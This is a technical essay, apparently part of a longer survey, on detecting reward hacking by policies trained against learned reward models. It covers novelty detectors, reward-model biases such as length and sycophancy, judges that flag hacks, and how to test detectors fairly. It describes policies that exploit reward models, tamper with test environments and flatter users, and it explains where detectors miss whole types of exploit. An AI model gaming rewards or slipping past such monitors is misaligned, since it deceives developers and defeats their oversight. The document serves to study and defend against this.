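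Benkert and colleagues found that relying only on early layers gave poor uncertainty estimates, which they attribute to the large amount of irrelevant information in those layers. Their method, TULIP, attaches small classifiers at several depths, estimates each one's uncertainty with a Gaussian process, and takes a weighted average. The weights depend on how often successive classifiers disagree about familiar images. In the 152-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, TULIP had an accuracy of 94.2 percent and an AUROC of 0.945 on house numbers, against 0.847 for SNGP. Adding the small classifiers to an already trained ImageNet network left its accuracy unchanged and raised the AUROC for corrupted images from 0.867 to 0.885.

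*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) provides weaker support. Combining an early and a late layer of a CIFAR-10 network gave an average AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.927 for the late layer alone. The comparison used one random seed, and the gap is about as large as the usual variation between seeds. The gain came from images of house numbers and random noise. The two versions performed equally well on unfamiliar classes of object, which are the better guide to subtle exploits.

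Reward training usually changes the earlier layers too. If the developer freezes the lower half of the network during training, that half keeps the base model's features exactly, and the detector can use it as a frozen encoder without running a second network. This works only if the lower half already represents the relevant attribute. The effect on preference accuracy is unknown, though it should be smaller than the effect of freezing everything below the head.

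Using many layers also creates more chances for false alarms. If each of 32 independent layer scores had its own threshold at the 99th percentile for familiar responses, 27.5 percent of familiar responses would exceed at least one threshold. The developer should therefore combine the scores and use familiar responses to set a single threshold for the combined score.

### Comparing the costs

The methods differ in how they affect accuracy on the main task. GRM improved preference accuracy in most comparisons. Teacher-Guided Training improved classification accuracy on average, but lowered it by 4.1 points on yoga poses. SNGP usually reduced classification accuracy. DUQ, which uses the gradient penalty, reached only 88.9 percent on CIFAR-10 with 50 layers and failed to train on CIFAR-100.

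GRM needs no extra data or second reward model, but the text loss takes additional memory and computation. Teacher-Guided Training runs every training example through the teacher, and SNGP needs one more pass over the data to compute C. The work after training may be a larger burden than this extra computation. Each method produces a new reward model with new errors, so the developer has to measure its accuracy again, collect new reference features and reset the thresholds. A developer can avoid this by adding a separate frozen encoder to a reward model already in use.

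A feature that survives training may still be too faint for a detector that uses shrinkage, even if a probe that rescales every feature could find it. The text loss and the teacher loss both work through trainable heads that can amplify faint features, so they encourage the network to keep the information in a feature but not necessarily the feature's scale. One untested remedy for Teacher-Guided Training is to keep the extra head and measure distance in its output. That output approximates the teacher's features at their original relative sizes.

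When a reward model keeps more features, each one can count for less in the total distance, whereas InfoRM's compression has the opposite effect. A reward model trained to keep more features may therefore also need a novelty score computed over small groups of directions, such as those linked to suspected exploits by comparing matched pairs.

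## Testing a detector on an optimized policy's exploits

Most of the evidence on which features to use comes from image classes, text topics and obvious faults, such as the repetition and needless refusals that GPT-4 labelled in the InfoRM experiments. A detector can do well on all of these and still miss a subtle exploit. To test for this, a developer has to collect several types of exploit and judge their quality without using the reward model or the detector. The developer can then check whether each feature space separates the exploits from otherwise similar good responses.

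### Starting from known biases

A reward model's biases suggest which exploits a policy might find. Fein and colleagues measured five biases in five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art and one an older model built on a network called DeBERTa. For four of the biases, they changed one attribute of the question or answer and recorded how the reward model's choices changed. For style, the fifth bias, they calculated how much more likely a text was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The table also shows the effect of the correction described earlier, which removes each bias's direction from the features.

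| Bias | Main result | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Lengthening correct solutions changed accuracy by +34 points in the DeBERTa model and by −8 to −25 in the others | Gap shrank to 6 points or less |
| Overconfidence | Hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by 23 points on average | Average penalty within 4 points of zero in every model |
| Answer order | Accuracy varied with the correct option's position, with a standard deviation of 1 to 28 points | Clear reduction in three models |
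| Sycophancy | Models chose a user's wrong suggestion on 24 to 63 percent of questions they otherwise got right | No consistent improvement |
| Model-specific style | Average correlation with reward of about 0.1, and up to 0.37 for one language model | One direction captures style only partly |

Given the length results, a developer can't simply reuse another model's exploits. A padded answer may exploit the DeBERTa model, while a short wrong answer may exploit the other four, whose developers curated the training data to avoid favouring long answers. The developer should score candidate pairs with their own reward model and keep the pairs where the worse response scores higher.

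Sycophancy needs particular attention because the correction sometimes made it worse. On multiple-choice maths questions, the correction raised one model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 76 to 89 percent. Correct suggestions fixed only 28 percent of that model's errors with the correction, down from 96 percent without it. Since most of these models' features barely distinguish harmful from helpful agreement, a distance-based detector that uses them may well miss sycophancy.

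Even a successful length correction can harm a detector. Once the correction removes the length direction from the features, no distance computed from them can depend on that direction. The correction is a small, deliberate feature collapse, so the detector should use the uncorrected features.

*HARVE* (2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs that each match a good response with one designed to fool a reward model. Its five categories include broken reasoning, answers to a slightly different question, and fake or unsupported authority, which is close to the example of invented citations. *BiasReducer* (2026) adds formatting and emoji use to the usual list of biases. To find biases that nobody has listed, *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of a reward model's choices and filters them with counterfactual tests. This produced six candidate mechanisms from 50 pairs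 of responses.

### Letting the policy find its own exploits

Written examples cover only exploits that someone has thought of, and fixing one bias can lead the policy to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against one of the reward models above and subtracted a penalty for each token. As they raised the penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. A test set of padded answers would not have revealed this change.

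Lamparth and colleagues also prove, more generally, that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the policy towards another bias, even if the score uses each response's true quality. Their proof constructs four cases that differ only in the starting policy. All four give identical results on the fixed set, but the optimized policies turn out very differently. The theorem concerns corrections to rewards, but the same problem arises for novelty detectors. The exploits that appear depend on the starting policy, so a detection rate measured on a fixed collection may not hold for the policy that the developer is training.

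The test should include outputs from best-of-n selection and from a short reinforcement learning run against the actual reward model. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting policies from different model families. Saving outputs at several points in the run also helps, because early and late exploits may differ. A detector used as a training penalty needs to be retested on features the penalty does not use, because the policy has learned to keep the penalized distance small.

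### Labelling quality independently

Checkable answers provide quality labels that don't depend on the reward model or the detector. Labels from the reward model would count its errors as good responses, and labels from the detector would only confirm the detector's own output. Yu and colleagues, for example, counted a response as good only if its answer was correct. But a wrong answer isn't always an exploit, because some problems may be too hard for the policy. A stricter rule counts a wrong solution as an exploit only if it scored higher than a correct solution to the same problem.

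Even checkable answers require some care. The wrong solution that Yu and colleagues print fell from first to 996th out of 1,000 once they subtracted their novelty signal, but the signal may have responded to the missing answer line rather than the faulty reasoning. A checker that reads only that line would also reject correct solutions that omit it. The developer should look for the answer anywhere in the text and count a missing answer line as a separate type of fault. A reviewer can also check citations by looking up each reference in a library database.

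For qualities that no program can check, people should review the responses without seeing their rewards or distances. Language models are cheaper judges, but their reliability varies a lot. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) tested six of them on 5,021 prompts and responses from six datasets. Their task was to identify reward hacking, defined broadly as satisfying an evaluation without doing the intended task. At the same threshold, the best two judges wrongly flagged 2.2 and 3.5 percent of clean responses, while the worst flagged 35.3 percent.

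People should therefore check a sample of any automatic labels. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 6 percent from a manual audit of 50 runs that its rules had flagged and 50 that they had not. If that means 3 of the 50 flagged runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 1 to 17 percent. The paper also warns that its rules may miss new kinds of exploit, which is the same weakness the developer is testing for in the detector.

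### Matching on reward

Exploits have high rewards by definition, and a high reward guarantees some Mahalanobis distance in the features fed to the reward head. A detector can therefore separate exploits from average responses just by tracking the reward.

In the extreme case where a reward model's features have collapsed onto a single line, the Mahalanobis distance depends only on how far the reward is from average. If familiar rewards are Gaussian and every exploit has a reward 3 standard deviations above average, the detector has an AUROC of 0.997, even though the features hold no information about what makes a response an exploit. If the exploits are instead compared with good responses that have the same rewards, the AUROC falls to 0.5.

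The problem shrinks as the number of feature dimensions grows, but it doesn't disappear. Suppose the exploits have rewards 6 standard deviations above average and are otherwise typical. The reward alone would then give an AUROC of about 0.94 with 128 Gaussian features and about 0.61 with 4,096. An unmatched test therefore favours compact features such as InfoRM's over those of a large encoder, even when neither set contains the feature that marks the exploit.

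Best-of-n sampling makes this matching fairly easy. For each exploit, the developer can search the other solutions to the same problem for a correct one with nearly the same reward. If there is no close match, it is better to exclude the exploit from this comparison and report how many were excluded. The excluded exploits will often be those with the most extreme rewards, which a reward threshold could catch anyway.

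### Matching on prompt and length

Comparing responses to the same prompt removes differences in topic and difficulty, as well as any constant that the reward model adds to all rewards for a prompt. Pooled results can hide what happens within prompts. Fein and colleagues retested an earlier method of removing length bias. When they pooled all prompts, the method cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, the average was 0.116 with the method and 0.103 without it.

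Length is a strong predictor in related detection tasks. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that response length alone often detected hallucinations (false statements invented by a language model) as well as or better than more elaborate methods. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of reports on chest X-rays, length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence and information about the question raised this only to 0.858. For narrow questions with short answers of similar length, length alone scored 0.449, which is worse than guessing.

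If there are too few responses to match on length, the developer can report results for short and long responses separately. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a detector that uses a language model's internal features. When the responses were split into quarters by length, the detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in every quarter, so length can't explain most of its success. Its AUROC was 0.865 among the longest tenth, but that estimate is based on only 31 responses and has a margin of error of 0.08.

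Differences in answer length can confound tests for other properties, such as sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A detector that only responds to short answers could therefore appear to detect sycophancy.

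When the exploit is length, the test needs a long response whose content justifies its length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a useful method in which a language model rewrites an answer to sound broad but say little, then rewrites that vague version to be more precise at about the same length. Because the model writes both versions, its style is less likely to reveal which is which. The same approach works for formatting. *SteerRM* (2026) compares answers with the same content in plain text and in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type.

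### Comparing feature spaces on the same responses

The developer can now run the same exploits and matched good responses through the reward model, its base model and an encoder from a different pretraining run. Each detector should use the same reference set and a threshold that flags the same share of held-out familiar responses. It also helps to test reward and response length as detectors. If either separates exploits from good responses much better than chance, the matching has failed.

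Suppose there are 100 exploits of one type, and the detectors catch them as follows:

| | Encoder flags | Encoder doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model's features flag** | 55 | 5 |
| **Reward model's features don't flag** | 25 | 15 |

The reward model's features catch 60 exploits and the encoder's catch 80. The developer can learn more from the 30 exploits on which they disagree than from these totals. If the detectors were equally good, the 30 would split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would happen by chance about once in 3,000 tests. The 25 that only the encoder catches are the best candidates for feature collapse. A probe can then show whether the reward model's features have lost the information that distinguishes these exploits or whether other variation obscures it. Detecting the 15 that both miss may require another encoder or a different novelty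 score.

A detector is useful for catching exploits only to the extent that it flags them more often than the matched good responses. If the encoder flags 80 percent of the exploits and 75 percent of the matched good responses, it is mainly reacting to something the two groups share, such as a new style of writing.

### Reporting each type separately

Suppose the test set has 20 exploits of each of five types. A detector that catches every exploit of four types and none of the fifth has an overall detection rate of 80 percent. So does a detector that catches 16 of the 20 in each type, but only the first would let a policy use one type of exploit repeatedly without being detected.

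Results from Quan and colleagues show that a pooled score can hide weak performance on some datasets. Their best judge had an AUROC of 0.962 on the pooled data. But the four strongest judges tested on all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on two datasets of long tasks with tools than on the rest, and the share of hacks they caught was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. These two datasets also differed from the others in length, subject and labelling, so the use of tools may not be the cause. Pooling can also inflate an AUROC, because it gives credit for ranking an obvious hack from one dataset above an obviously clean response from another.

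Results from small groups of cases need a margin of error. The best judge was right on 72.1 percent of cases in which a model either tampered with its testing environment or behaved properly in a similar task, but there were at most 43 such cases, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 57 to 83 percent. As a rough guide, if a detector misses all n exploits of a type, its true detection rate for that type is probably below 3/n. If it misses all 30 exploits in a test, that is therefore enough to show that it catches no more than about a tenth of that type, but 30 exploits are too few to compare two detectors whose detection rates differ by a few percentage points.

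### How many alarms are right

A detector's usefulness also depends on how common exploits are. If 100 of 10,000 responses are exploits, a detector that catches 80 percent of exploits and wrongly flags 1 percent of other responses will flag 80 exploits and 99 other responses. Only about 45 percent of the responses it flags are then exploits.

| Share of responses that are exploits | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
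|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 10% | 800 | 90 | 90% |

The same detector can therefore seem unreliable early in training, when exploits are rare, and very reliable once the policy has learned to exploit the reward model. By then the developer may have lost much of the benefit of an early warning.

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is also hard to achieve. Quan and colleagues measured rates of 2.2 and 3.5 percent for their two best judges. At those rates, with the same 80 percent detection and an exploit rate of 1 percent, only 27 and 19 percent of alarms would be right. A threshold set on the starting policy's responses may produce even more false alarms, because good responses from the optimized policy are partly novel too. If the detector flags 10 percent of them, it raises 990 false alarms per 10,000 responses, and only 7 percent of all alarms are right.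 The developer should measure the false-alarm rate on good responses from the optimized policy rather than assume that the rate set on the reference set still holds.

### Reading a silent detector

When a detector doesn't flag a response, the developer learns only that the response is within the threshold distance of the reference set in the features the detector measures. The response could still differ in ways those features don't capture.

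In the example above, the detector leaves 9,821 of the 10,000 responses unflagged, and 20 of those are exploits. The exploit rate among unflagged responses is therefore 0.2 percent, down from 1 percent overall. But if the detector catches every exploit of four types and none of the fifth, all 20 belong to the fifth type. That type makes up 0.2 percent of all responses and 0.2 percent of the unflagged ones, so the absence of a flag is no evidence that a response is free of this type of exploit.

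Reviewing unflagged responses can reveal such a gap, but a reviewer sampling at random would need to read nearly 1,400 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20 missed exploits. Starting with high-reward responses is more efficient because exploits have high rewards. If all the exploits are among the tenth of responses with the highest rewards, reading about 125 unflagged responses from that group would give the same chance. Lamparth and colleagues also advise tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the optimized policy's outputs. If one of these changes steadily while the detector raises no flags, the developer has a specific type of response to review and add to the next test.
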